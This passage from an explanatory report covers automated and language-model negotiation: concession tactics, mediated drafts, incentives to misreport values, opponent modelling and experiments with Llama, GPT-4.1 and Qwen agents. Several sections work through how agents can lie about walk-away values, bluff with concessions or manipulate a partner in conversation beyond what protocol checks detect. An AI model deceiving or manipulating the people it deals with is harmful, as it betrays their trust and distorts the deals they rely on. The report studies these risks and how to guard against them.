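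Breaking a large negotiation into two-way deals can miss an agreement that everyone would prefer. Endriss describes three agents in a circle, each holding its second-favourite item while the neighbour on its left holds its favourite. No two of them would both agree to a swap, but a three-way exchange would give everyone their favourite.

### Conceding against a deadline

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, designed agents for cases where neither side knows how the other scores a deal, or even whether an acceptable deal exists. Their example was how British Telecom priced a new network for a customer. The sales, design, legal and surveying departments each had a software agent, as did the outside firms that ran credit checks. These agents bargained over the price, quality and timing of one another's services.

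These agents choose their offers using tactics, each of which sets the next offer on one issue according to one consideration, such as the time left, the resources left or the other side's recent behaviour. A strategy weights the tactics and adjusts those weights as the talks go on. For instance, an agent might mostly imitate its partner at first, then give more weight to the time left as the deadline approaches.

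In a simple version of the time-based tactic, the housing agent starts by demanding its best result, 12 points, and lowers its demand to its walk-away value of 0 by the deadline. Its demand at time t is 12 × (1 − t^(1/e)), where t runs from 0 to 1 and e controls how early it concedes. Halfway through the talks, an agent with e = 1 demands 6 points, so it would accept the low-rise. With e = 0.2 it still demands 11.6, so it would accept only the towers. With e = 5 its demand has dropped to about 1.6, and it would accept any of the four plans.

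If both agents use e = 1, they settle on the mid-rise after a third of the available time. If the housing agent is stubborn (e = 0.2) and the green-space agent isn't (e = 1), the green-space agent accepts the towers after two thirds of the time, while the housing agent is still demanding more than 10 points. If both are stubborn, they settle on the mid-rise after about 80% of the time. Stubbornness therefore gets an agent a better deal against a softer opponent, and in this example it only delays agreement with an equally stubborn one. It would do more harm if the agents had different deadlines, or needed many rounds to find a plan that suited them both.

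Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024) point out in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* that an agent with a good fallback can take more risk and hold out for a better deal, because failing to agree would do it little harm.

Since 2010, researchers have compared strategies of this kind in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. Entrants write agents that bargain over several issues before a deadline, without seeing their opponents' scores. A competition is useful because a strategy's value depends on what the other agents do, as the stubborn housing agent shows. For the same reason, an agent that wins against one field of opponents may do badly against another.

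### A mediator with a single draft

Offers and counter-offers become unwieldy when an agreement has dozens of clauses that affect one another. In the early 2000s, Mark Klein and colleagues studied an alternative in which a mediator repeatedly suggests changes to a single draft. The two agents vote on each change without revealing how they score the drafts, and the mediator keeps the change only if both vote for it.

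When agents approve only improvements, whoever chooses the order of the suggestions can choose the outcome. In the rail yard example, if the mediator starts from the derelict yard and suggests the towers first, both agents vote yes, because 12 and 2 are both better than 0. Every other plan is then worse for the housing agent, so it votes no to all of them and the towers win. If the mediator had suggested mostly park first, that plan would have won instead.

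In simulations with long contracts, Klein and colleagues found that agents did better if they sometimes accepted a change that made them slightly worse off, especially early on. This let them move from a mediocre draft to one that was better for both. But an agent that accepted small losses did badly against a partner that always refused them, so each agent had an incentive to refuse.

### Language-model agents under a formal protocol

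AI agents from different companies can now negotiate through common technical standards such as Google's Agent2Agent, which more than 150 organisations had adopted by 2026. Agent2Agent fixes the format of messages but not their content, so it does not ensure that deals are efficient or that agents are honest. Albayaydh and Zhao tested whether adding classical bargaining rules would help.

In Albayaydh and Zhao's main task, two agents divided two goods, with 100 units of each. One agent valued the first good at 2 points a unit and the second at 1 point, and the other agent had the opposite values. Giving each agent all of its preferred good produces a joint value of 400, while splitting both goods evenly produces 300, or 75% of the maximum. Some pairs talked freely. Others had to alternate offers in a fixed format, and for some of these a separate program also sent back any message that broke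 the rules. The researchers ran 30 trials of each version with two models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout.

| Model | Version | Reached agreement | Average joint value of agreements, as % of maximum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Protocol | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Protocol with checking | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
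| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Protocol | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Protocol with checking | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

The protocol's effect on the agreement rate is smaller than it looks. Llama 3.1 8B apparently failed to reach agreement in three conversations, but when the researchers read them, they found two agreements that their software had missed, which puts the true rate near 97%. The protocol did help Llama 4 Scout find better trades, but Llama 3.1 8B barely improved on an even split. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that models may favour even splits because they sound fair, or may concede too readily because their training rewards agreeableness, but the experiment tested neither explanation.

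The checking program made Llama 3.1 8B's results more consistent. Its effect on Llama 4 Scout was too small to draw much of a conclusion from 30 trials.

In another task, three agents had to agree on who should do each of five jobs. They succeeded once in 24 attempts. This is weak evidence about three-way bargaining in general, because the agents had to settle on exactly the same assignment within six rounds, and a programming error gave every version the same instructions.

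Both models were small and well behind the best available in 2026, and each negotiated only with copies of itself. Stronger models might find the trades these missed, but they might also be better at exploiting a protocol.

### When lying pays

Many procedures that rely on agents' reported scores give the agents a reason to misstate them. Suppose the two agents send their scores to a computer that applies Nash's rule. If both are honest, it selects the mid-rise, which is worth 4 points to the green-space agent. But suppose the green-space agent falsely claims that it could get a temporary meadow on the site, worth 3 points to it, without anyone's consent. The computer treats the meadow as a real fallback and selects the low-rise, so the green-space agent gains a point by lying and the housing agent loses 3.

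The green-space agent does even better with a bigger lie. If it claims a walk-away value of 5, the computer selects mostly park, which is worth 6 to the agent. But the housing agent can lie too, for example by claiming a walk-away value of 7.

| | Green space is honest | Green space claims 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Housing is honest | Mid-rise (9, 4) | Mostly park (2, 6) |
| Housing claims 7 | Towers (12, 2) | No agreement (0, 0) |

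Each agent does best when it lies and the other is honest. If both lie, no plan appears acceptable to both, and the yard stays derelict even though all four plans would have been better for everyone.

Better rules can sometimes remove the incentive to lie. In a standard example of that incentive, from the 1990s, two postmen share out their letters to save walking. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who walks the whole 8-kilometre round, so each expects to walk 4 kilometres. Suppose one hides a letter for a nearby house, so that he seems to need only a 6-kilometre trip to deliver his own letters. Asking him to walk 8 would then be unreasonable, so the other postman takes all the declared letters, and the liar walks only the 2 kilometres needed to deliver the hidden one.

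If the postmen can use a weighted coin, Nash's rule gives the liar a 3/8 chance of walking the whole round. He still has to deliver the hidden letter if he wins the toss, so he expects to walk 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 kilometres, which is farther than if he had been honest.

A postman who invents a letter can also be caught, because the deal may require him to hand it over, but a group that exaggerates how much it cares about open land can't be caught this way because there is nothing for it to hand over.

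Auctions offer another way to reward honesty. In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 90 to one bidder, and the others bid 65 and 40. Bidding 90 wins the item for 65. A higher bid would not change the price, and a lower one would either leave the price the same or lose the item, so the bidder cannot do better than bidding the item's true value.

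Albayaydh and Zhao ran this auction 30 times with each of their two models, and the right bidder won every time. Llama 4 Scout always bid exactly 90. Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its other bids ranged from 75 to 100. Those bids fell on both sides of 90 and averaged about 89, so they look more like imprecision than an attempt to cheat. Still, a company that checked only who won could change the model behind its agent without noticing a change in how honestly the agent bids.

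### Limits on honest bargaining

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no such trick can fully solve the problem of a single buyer and a single seller. Suppose the town wants a strip of land next to the rail yard, and only the owner knows what the strip is worth to the owner, while only the town knows what it is worth to the town. An ideal procedure would meet four conditions:

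- Both sides do best by reporting their values honestly.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- The sale goes ahead exactly when the land is worth more to the town than to the owner.
- No outside money is needed.

The theorem shows that no procedure can meet all four conditions if the two values are independent and either could be the higher.

The first three are easy to meet if the town pays the amount the owner reports and the owner receives the amount the town reports. Neither side's report then affects its own price, so neither has a reason to lie. But if the land is worth 8 to the town and 5 to the owner, the town pays 5 and the owner receives 8, so someone else has to provide the missing 3. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other arrangement of payments can avoid such a shortfall without preventing some worthwhile sales or making someone worse off for taking part.

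Bargaining can still work well where the theorem applies. If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best procedure without a subsidy lets the sale go ahead whenever the buyer's value is at least 0.25 higher than the seller's, and it achieves 84% of the possible gains on average. The theorem doesn't apply if everyone already knows that the buyer values the land more, because a fixed price between the two values would then work. Nor does it apply if an authority can subsidize the sale or compel the parties to take part.

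Choosing a plan for the rail yard is a different problem, because the groups are not buying or selling anything. Albayaydh and Zhao cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, as a limit on what protocols can guarantee. The theorem covers rules that use people's reported rankings to choose among three or more options. If any ranking is possible and every option can win, the only rule that never rewards a false report is one that always picks the same person's top choice. Rules that also use reported strength of preference, such as Nash's, give people more to exaggerate.

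### Keeping agents honest

One remedy is a neutral arbiter who collects both sides' scores in confidence and announces only the chosen plan. This protects privacy and stops either side from adjusting its report after seeing the other's, but both can still lie, because the arbiter can apply the rule only to the numbers it receives. A comment on *Decomposing Negotiating Value Alignment between multiple agents* raises a similar problem with requiring both parties to commit to their stated values in advance. An agent could still predict what the other will report and commit to false values designed to exploit that report.

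An arbiter with the power to investigate could catch some lies about walk-away values, because those values depend partly on facts, such as who owns the site, whether a temporary meadow would need a permit and how long each group can wait. In the rail yard example, an arbiter could ask the green-space group to show that it could create the meadow alone, and set its walk-away value to zero if it couldn't. The lie that gained the group a point would then fail. But the group could get the same result by understating how much it likes the mid-rise, and no public record could prove that report wrong. If it reported 2 instead of 4, the product for the mid-rise would fall to 18 and the low-rise would win with 30.

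Software can check whether agents follow a protocol's rules. Albayaydh and Zhao's checking program rejects offers that are out of turn or that allocate more than exists, and it flags an offer that is worse for the sender than its previous one. In their auction design, each bidder first submits a coded fingerprint of its bid and reveals the bid later, so nobody can change a bid after seeing the others. These checks can't detect a false value that an agent reports consistently from the start, and Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that an agent can also manipulate its partner in ordinary language without breaking any rule the program can check.

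AI agents seem to allow deeper verification than people do, because an arbiter could read an agent's instructions. The arbiter would then be able to detect an agent that misreports the scores it was given, but not a group that wrote exaggerated scores into the instructions.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents built on language models commit to values instead of revealing scores. Scores for four plans show only how an agent ranks those plans. A stated value, such as "every child should be able to walk to a green space", also indicates how the agent will behave in situations nobody has listed. Knowing this value, the housing agent could look for a fifth plan, perhaps towers with a school garden open to the public, that satisfies it while giving up fewer homes. Under the proposal, agents would ask whether they could justify an agreement to each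 party, as well as whether it benefits them.

A commitment of this kind might discourage lying. A group that invoked children's access to nature to win the low-rise plan would find it awkward to oppose a playground on the next site. However, this works only if the same parties meet again and someone keeps track. Values stated in words are also open to interpretation, so a group could often find a reading that suits its interests in the new case.

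Edelman and colleagues present this as a research programme and report no negotiation experiments. They list as open questions how to turn such commitments into guarantees of cooperation, and how to stop agents from falsely claiming to have principles. Until someone answers the second question, an agent will have to compare a partner's stated values with what the partner offers and refuses.

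## How can one agent infer what another values?

An agent that can't trust its partner's stated scores can still learn from the partner's behaviour, because people who want different things tend to make different offers. An agent acting for a resident can interview them, but agents on the other side usually have only offers, conversation and past choices as evidence.

### Learning from offers

Suppose the housing agent knows that the green-space agent cares about open space and low buildings, but not which matters more to it. The housing agent starts by treating the two possibilities as equally likely. The green-space agent then makes an offer that allows taller buildings but gives up none of the park. The housing agent estimates that the probability of such an offer is 0.6 if the green-space agent cares most about open space and 0.2 if it cares most about low buildings.

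Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the observed move, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

| | Cares most about open space | Cares most about low buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Multiplied by the probability of the move | 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| Belief after one concession on height | 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 | 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 |
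| Multiplied again after a second such move | 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 | 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 |
| Belief after two concessions | 0.45/0.50 = 0.90 | 0.05/0.50 = 0.10 |

The housing agent can now propose a larger park in exchange for taller buildings, with some confidence that the other side will like the trade.

*Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (Hindriks and Tykhonov, 2008) extended this idea to negotiations over many issues. Each hypothesis ranks the issues by importance and turns the ranks into weights. With three issues, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The hypothesis also specifies, for each issue, whether the partner's score rises steadily with the quantity, falls steadily, or peaks at some point in between.

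The agent then needs to know how likely an offer is under each hypothesis, which depends on how much the partner is demanding at that stage. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that the partner opens with its favourite deal, worth 1 to it, and lowers its demand by 0.05 each round. By round 4, its offers should be worth about 0.8 to it. If an offer in that round would be worth 0.8 to the partner under one hypothesis and 0.6 under another, the agent shifts probability from the second hypothesis to the first.

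The size of the shift depends on how sure the agent is about the partner's tactics. Hindriks and Tykhonov use a bell curve centred on the predicted value. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the offer favours the first hypothesis by about 7.4 to 1, but with 0.2 the ratio is only about 1.6 to 1.

Among deals that are about equally good for itself, the agent uses its estimates to propose the one it expects the partner to like best. It lowers its own demand only when it can't find another such deal that it expects the partner to prefer.

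In a test with four issues and 810,000 possible deals, the learning agent reached an agreement worth 0.83 to itself and 0.76 to its partner. An agent that conceded without modelling its partner got 0.64, and its partner got 0.56. A third agent, which had some knowledge of the subject but assumed that its partner cared equally about every issue, got 0.78, and its partner got 0.77. Most of the improvement therefore did not require learning the partner's priorities.

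The number of hypotheses grows very quickly with the number of issues, since ten issues can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways. Hindriks and Tykhonov had the agent estimate each issue separately in a ten-issue negotiation. It still reached a better agreement than its rivals, but without prior knowledge of the subject it sometimes made an offer that was worse for both sides than an earlier one.

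These tests measured the quality of the deals but not how closely the learned model matched the partner's true preferences. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2016), a survey of such methods, gives guidelines for measuring the success of each type of model.

### How the evidence can mislead

What an agent infers about its partner's values depends heavily on how it assumes the partner concedes. A partner that holds out until just before the deadline might still be demanding 97% of its best result halfway through a 20-round negotiation. Hindriks and Tykhonov's linear assumption predicts 50% at that point. An agent using it would favour hypotheses under which the partner had already made a large sacrifice, and so could get the partner's priorities badly wrong. Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that an agent that is too certain about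 its partner's tactics may reach incorrect results.

The rail-yard numbers rest on a similar assumption, that a party concedes first on the issue it cares about least. Suppose the green-space group instead prefers to make progress on its most important issue first. It would then concede on height with probability 0.2 if it cared most about open space and 0.6 if it cared most about low buildings. After two such concessions, the housing agent should be 90% sure that the group cares most about low buildings, but it is instead 90% sure that the group cares most about open space.

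The green-space agent could also mislead the housing agent on purpose. If the green-space agent cares most about low buildings, it could still concede on height twice while insisting on a large park, because early offers aren't binding. Once the housing agent believed the park mattered most to its counterpart, the green-space agent could pretend to be reluctant, give up some of the park, and demand low buildings in return.

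The housing agent can guard against bluffing by including it in its calculations. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that an agent that cared most about low buildings would bluff, and that a bluffer would concede on height with probability 0.6, the same as an agent that sincerely cared most about open space. The probability it assigns to open space coming first then rises to 0.60 after one concession and 0.64 after two. That probability never passes two thirds, however many concessions the agent sees, because a bluffer's offers look the same as sincere ones. This caution will also make the agent slower to spot good trades with an honest partner.

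### Reasoning about what the other side thinks

To bluff, an agent has to consider what its partner will conclude from its offers. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to reason about what others believe and want. This reasoning can be nested, as in "she thinks that I want the park".

In *Negotiating with other minds*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) tested how much this helps by having simple programs bargain in a board game called Colored Trails. Two players each try to reach a goal tile on a five-by-five board, and each gives up a chip of the matching colour for every step. The players can trade chips, but neither knows the other's goal. They take turns making offers, and each round takes one point off both scores.

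A zero-order agent has no theory of mind, so it learns which kinds of offer its partner tends to accept without considering why. A first-order agent considers what its partner might want. When it receives an offer, it rules out any goal tile for which the trade would leave its partner worse off.

A second-order agent also considers what its own offers reveal. In one example, the agent could make an offer that would let a first-order partner rule out five of the agent's possible goals, or one that would rule out only two. The first offer would help the partner propose a trade that suits both of them, while the second would leave the partner less certain of the agent's goal. The agent chooses the offer it expects to give it the higher score.

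In the simulations, zero-order agents could trade well together, but each did better by being slow to adjust its offers. When neither adjusted at all, negotiations failed. A first-order agent prevented this by taking its partner's goals into account, but a stubborn zero-order partner then took the larger share of the gains. Second-order agents usually did better than first-order partners, and two second-order agents divided the gains fairly evenly.

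More sophisticated reasoning did not directly raise the agents' combined score. Two second-order agents had a lower best total than two zero-order agents, partly because the second-order agents used rounds on offers they expected their partners to reject. But second-order pairs were more stable, because the learning speed that gave each agent its highest score also gave the pair its highest total, so neither agent had a reason to become more stubborn.

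Twenty-seven students also played against the programs. On average, they scored 60 points more than zero-order agents, 50 points less than first-order agents, and about the same as second-order agents. The students' offers looked more like second-order reasoning when they faced a second-order agent, although nobody had told them that their partners differed in this way.

The later study *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) examined how many levels of theory of mind are worth having. Two agents each made a single offer to the same third player, who took the better one or refused both. All the goals were visible, so the agents only had to predict one another's behaviour.

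Agents that made offers benefited from up to three levels of reasoning, but a fourth level did not help significantly. The player who received the offers and the group as a whole benefited only from the first two levels. Much of the benefit went to the receiving player. In the most predictable version, replacing two zero-order rivals with two second-order ones raised that player's gain from 21.4 points to 28.1, but reduced each rival's gain from 15.0 to 14.4. Each rival made a more generous offer because it expected the other to do so.

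The benefit also depended on how often the situation repeated. When the board, chips and goals stayed the same for a thousand games, a zero-order agent learned good offers by trial and error. Against a zero-order rival, a first-order agent gained 16.8 points, only 2 more than a zero-order agent would have. When all three changed from game to game, the first-order agent gained 22.0 points and its zero-order rival gained nothing. Most planning disputes are closer to the second case, because a town rarely decides the future of the same site twice.

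### Reading the conversation

Negotiators also explain themselves, and a statement such as "the park matters more to us than the height" could save several rounds of guessing. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto et al., 2026) added such statements as evidence to Hindriks and Tykhonov's method.

A language model extracts from each message a target, such as an issue or a specific option, and a stance towards it, such as "prefer" or "oppose". Luce's choice axiom then turns the result into a probability. It assumes that a party's chance of expressing a preference for an issue equals that issue's share of the total weight.

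Suppose the green-space agent says that open space is important to it. The housing agent's first hypothesis gives open space a weight of 0.7 and its second gives it 0.3, and the housing agent uses these weights as the probabilities that the green-space agent would make this statement. After one concession on height, the housing agent's belief in the first hypothesis was 0.75. The statement raises it to (0.75 × 0.7)/(0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3) = 0.875.

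Konishi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated dispute about building a sports facility. Six parties, two of which held vetoes, had to settle five issues within 24 rounds. Of the 720 possible deals, only 21 were acceptable to at least five parties, including both veto holders, and only 3 were acceptable to all six. The researchers ran each version 500 times with GPT-4.1, which is well behind the best models of late 2026.

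| How all six agents estimated preferences | Final deal acceptable to all six | Acceptable to at least five, including veto holders | Average squared error of the lead agent's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers and conversation | 62% | 89% | 159 |
| Offers only | 56% | 92% | 189 |
| Language model guessed the scores directly | 32% | 69% | 163 |
| No explicit estimates | 37% | 76% | – |

Explicit estimates based on offers accounted for most of the improvement over ordinary prompting. Adding the conversation made unanimous deals somewhat more common but slightly reduced the share of deals that met the weaker standard.

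The accuracy of the estimates doesn't fully explain these results. Direct guesses by the language model were almost as accurate on average as the combined method, yet they led to about half as many unanimous deals. Konishi and colleagues suggest that their method helped because its errors were more evenly spread across the parties. But its errors for individual parties ranged from 99 to 217, compared with 96 to 238 for direct guesses, and this difference seems too small to explain the gap in deals. Under every method, someone proposed a workable deal in at least 93% of runs, so the agents' main difficulty was settling on one.

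The method assumes that the parties mean what they say, and it treats their words and offers as independent evidence. A bluffer would coordinate them, for example by praising the park while conceding on height, and the housing agent would count the same deception twice. The method also doesn't estimate walk-away values, so an agent could learn its partner's priorities without learning the least it would accept.

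In *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, Cui and Lin (2026) tried a similar approach on records of people bargaining over food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Each person had a private priority ranking of the three items, so there were six possible rankings. A small language model scored how well the conversation fitted each ranking, and a Bayesian step converted the scores into probabilities.

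Cui and Lin measured the results with the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Giving all six rankings equal probability scores 0.139. The system scored 0.085 on 150 conversations that it hadn't seen in training. A second small model, trained to state the probabilities itself, scored 0.114. Cui and Lin also asked a much larger model for its best guess five times and used how often it gave each ranking as the probability. It scored 0.194, worse than equal probabilities, and often gave too much probability to a wrong ranking.

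The small model also did worse than equal odds when it scored each message separately, without context. This suggests that a single remark reveals little about someone's priorities.

An agent also has to act on what it has inferred. The second small model's top guess was correct in 116 of the decisions that Cui and Lin examined, but in 67 of those it did not take the action that its own estimate supported. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) likewise found that language-model agents often have accurate information about what a partner wants but gain little from it.

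### Learning values from choices

To predict what the green-space group will accept at the next site, the housing agent needs to learn which values underlie the group's preferences and how much the group weighs each value.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) infer what an agent values in two steps. First, experts compare pairs of options on one value at a time, for example by judging which of two car journeys is more sustainable, and a neural network learns scores that fit their answers. Second, the system observes someone's choices and adjusts the weight on each value until an agent with those weights would choose the same way. This second step is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain observed behaviour.

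A single choice can mislead an observer about an agent's priorities. In one example, a traveller gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. A route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a slightly slower highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 for the city and 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 for the highway. The traveller takes the highway because its total is higher, but an observer might wrongly conclude that the traveller values sustainability more than efficiency.

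A choice usually narrows the weights to a range. Suppose a resident rates the towers 10 for shelter and 1 for nature, and the low-rise plan 4 and 7. If the resident prefers the towers, the weight on shelter must be above 0.5, but it could be 0.55 or 0.95. A comparison with a mid-rise plan rated 8 and 4 would narrow the range, because only someone with a weight above 0.6 would still prefer the towers.

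Observing more of an agent's choices doesn't help separate two values if both always favor the same option. In one simulation, drivers on a map based on Shanghai's roads cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. One driver's true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency. The system inferred 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447, and still predicted the driver's routes perfectly. Roads that saved time also tended to save fuel, so the system gave sustainability some weight even though the driver gave it none. If a new road were faster but used more fuel, the inferred weights might predict the wrong route.

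The four rail-yard plans have the same problem, because the plans with more park also have lower buildings. A resident who wants open space and one who dislikes tall buildings could rank all four in the same order. To tell the two residents apart, the housing agent would have to ask about a plan that breaks the pattern, such as a single tall tower beside a large park.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues developed a method for inferring the values of whole societies. People compare two courses of action at a time, including poor ones they would never choose, and say which they prefer overall and which better serves each value. The system learns one shared set of scores for how well actions serve each value, then groups people who give the values similar weights.

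Tests of the method used simulated firefighters, who balanced professional practice against saving lives at all costs, and simulated drivers, who balanced reaching their destination against safety and comfort. On comparisons left out of training, a group's learned weights matched its members' preferences about 97% of the time for the firefighters and 91% for the drivers. The method summarised the drivers' 14 different value systems in four to six groups. In a town, a summary like this could hide a small minority whose priorities resembled a larger group's on most questions but not on the one in dispute.

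These simulated agents added up weighted scores, so the tests don't show how well the method would describe people who reason differently. A weighted sum implies that enough of one value can always make up for a loss of another, but some residents might refuse any plan that shaded a playground, however many homes it provided.

Both methods also assume that people broadly agree about how well each option serves each value. The Optimists in the Bloomfield Track dispute, for example, put the environment first but supported the road. A system that relied on experts who thought the road was harmful would infer that the Optimists cared more about the local community. The method for societies could detect the problem, because it collects each person's ratings of how well the options serve each value, and the Optimists' ratings would fit the shared scores badly. But with only one set of scores for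 everyone, it still could not record that the two sides disagreed about the facts.

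## Do language-model agents understand each other's values, and does it help?

Most language-model agents read the conversation and write a reply without explicitly calculating what their partner values, as a Bayesian partner model would. Any estimate they make stays implicit, and its accuracy is hard to judge from a transcript, because an agent can be polite, responsive and quick to agree while misjudging what the other side wants. Researchers have therefore built negotiations in which they know each side's true priorities and can score every possible deal.

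### Easy agreements, poor deals

Li and colleagues ran 160 negotiations across 40 scenarios based on their five-issue job offers and supply contracts. Each side had a points sheet that added up to 100 and a walk-away value of 30% of its maximum. Language models from two families swapped roles. Li and colleagues don't name the families, so it is hard to tell how far the models were behind the best ones of 2026.

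The agents reached agreement in 96.2% of the negotiations, after about six turns on average. To judge the deals, the researchers compared them with the average result of picking at random from the packages that both sides would have accepted.

| | Language-model agents | Random acceptable package |
|---|---|---|
| Deals on the Pareto frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Available joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
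| Compatible issue missed | 76.6% | 75.2% |

Only one deal in 154 was on the efficient frontier, but this is a harsh test because a single slightly wrong setting can move a deal off it. The loss of joint value is more informative, and by that measure the agents beat chance. Their deals lost 3.7 percentage points less than random packages from the same scenarios, a reduction of about 15%.

The result for the compatible issue, where both sides wanted the same setting, is harder to excuse. The agents agreed on that setting no more often than if they had picked a package at random, which would include it about a quarter of the time. This is like the two rail-yard groups agreeing on a plan without the footpath they both wanted.

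Dishonesty explains little of the loss. Agents told to describe their priorities truthfully lost 19.5% of joint value, and agents allowed to misrepresent them lost 21.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Mistaking one's own priorities for the partner's

Li and colleagues then froze the transcripts and asked a language model what each side wanted. They used nine versions of the question for each side in every negotiation, for a total of 2,880 probes. Each version kept the partner's offers the same and changed one other thing, so a change in the answer could not come from a change in the offers.

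When the model answered as one of the negotiators, it identified the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among five issues. It recognised the compatible issue in only 36.9% of cases, and its estimates of the partner's walk-away value were off by an average of 23 points out of 100. Assuming that the partner's walk-away value matched its own would have been far more accurate, since both were 30% of the maximum. The model's stated confidence barely differed between right and wrong answers about the top priority, averaging 0.54 and 0.52 respectively.

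The most revealing test changed only the reader's own points. For example, an outside reader might see a transcript of the rail-yard talks and try to infer what the green-space agent cares about most. In one version, the reader's own points sheet weights the issues as the green-space agent's does, and in the other, the reader has the opposite priorities. The transcript is identical, so a reader who relied only on the evidence would give the same answer both times.

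The model named its partner's top priority correctly 66.6% of the time when its own priority sheet matched the partner's, and 51.6% of the time when its sheet was the opposite. Nothing in the transcript can explain this 15-point difference. Accuracy was higher when copying its own priorities would give the right answer, a pattern psychologists call projection.

Projecting one's own values onto someone else can be a sensible guess when the two are probably similar. But negotiators usually meet because they want different things, and in these scenarios the two sides' top priorities always differed. A housing-group agent that projected its values would tend to overestimate how much the green-space group cared about homes. Projection will also make agents look more perceptive than they are in tests where the two sides happen to have similar values.

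Other irrelevant changes had less effect. Rewriting the partner's messages in an assertive tone instead of an accommodating one raised accuracy from 47.2% to 52.5%. Describing the partner as senior or junior did not change how accurately the model identified the partner's top priority, although the model estimated slightly higher walk-away values for senior partners.

Li and colleagues also asked the model what the partner believed about the agent's own priorities. Its answer matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, even though that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. They conclude that agents track the conversation much better than the hidden preferences behind it. This evidence is weaker than the projection result because a single model answered the probes for both sides, and a model that reads the same transcript twice will often give matching answers. For the same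 reason, the probes show what one model could infer from the transcript, which may differ from what the negotiating agents believed at the time.

### Knowing what the partner wants and giving way anyway

More accurate partner models might not have improved these deals much. Agents lost 20.0% of the joint value in the half of the negotiations with the more accurate models, and 21.3% in the other half. But they found the compatible optimum more often in the more accurate half, in 26.7% of deals compared with 18.8%.

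*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* tested the effect of knowledge directly by telling agents what their partners wanted. Two copies of Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model from Alibaba, bargained over a car and had to settle ten terms, including the price, delivery date, model, colour and warranty. An informed agent received a list of its partner's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible. Its instructions also explained how to exploit the list, for example by demanding something in return for each critical item.

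The researchers ran 100 trials in each of four conditions. In the results below, 0 is an agent's walk-away value and 1 is its best possible deal.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Sum | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

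Informing the seller helped the buyer. The seller's own score fell by 0.044, which could be due to chance, but the seller showed no sign of the expected advantage from the information. In a repeat of the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller again raised the buyer's score (by 0.070) and slightly lowered the seller's. Informing only the buyer made little difference to the buyer's score with either model.

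The agents had noticed the list. The researchers used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs from its written reasoning, and counted a belief as correct if it named one of the partner's five most important terms and the right direction. Informed buyers passed 70% accuracy by the middle of the negotiation, while sellers improved more slowly.

To see how the agents used this knowledge, the researchers calculated two numbers each time an agent revised its offer. *Concession* measures how far the offer moved towards what the agent believed its partner wanted. *Own gain* is the average movement on the agent's own most important terms, and is positive if the offer moved in the agent's favour.

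Suppose every term in the rail-yard talks runs from 0 to 1, and the housing agent believes its partner wants a larger park. The agent raises the park's size from 0.3 to 0.5, a concession of 0.2. Its own two priorities are the number of homes, which drops by 0.1 to make room, and an early completion date, which stays the same. Its gain is the average of these two changes, (−0.1 + 0)/2 = −0.05, so it has conceded without getting anything in return. If it had also asked for a completion date 0.3 earlier, its gain would have been (−0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.1.

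In the car negotiations, an agent's own gain was usually close to zero or negative when it made a concession. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. When the two sides wanted different options on terms such as the model and the interior, buyers got their way in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

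The final price also depended little on how much either side cared about price. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, it closely followed the first price proposed. People show a similar tendency, known as anchoring. In a town's negotiation over building heights, the first height mentioned could matter more than either group's priorities.

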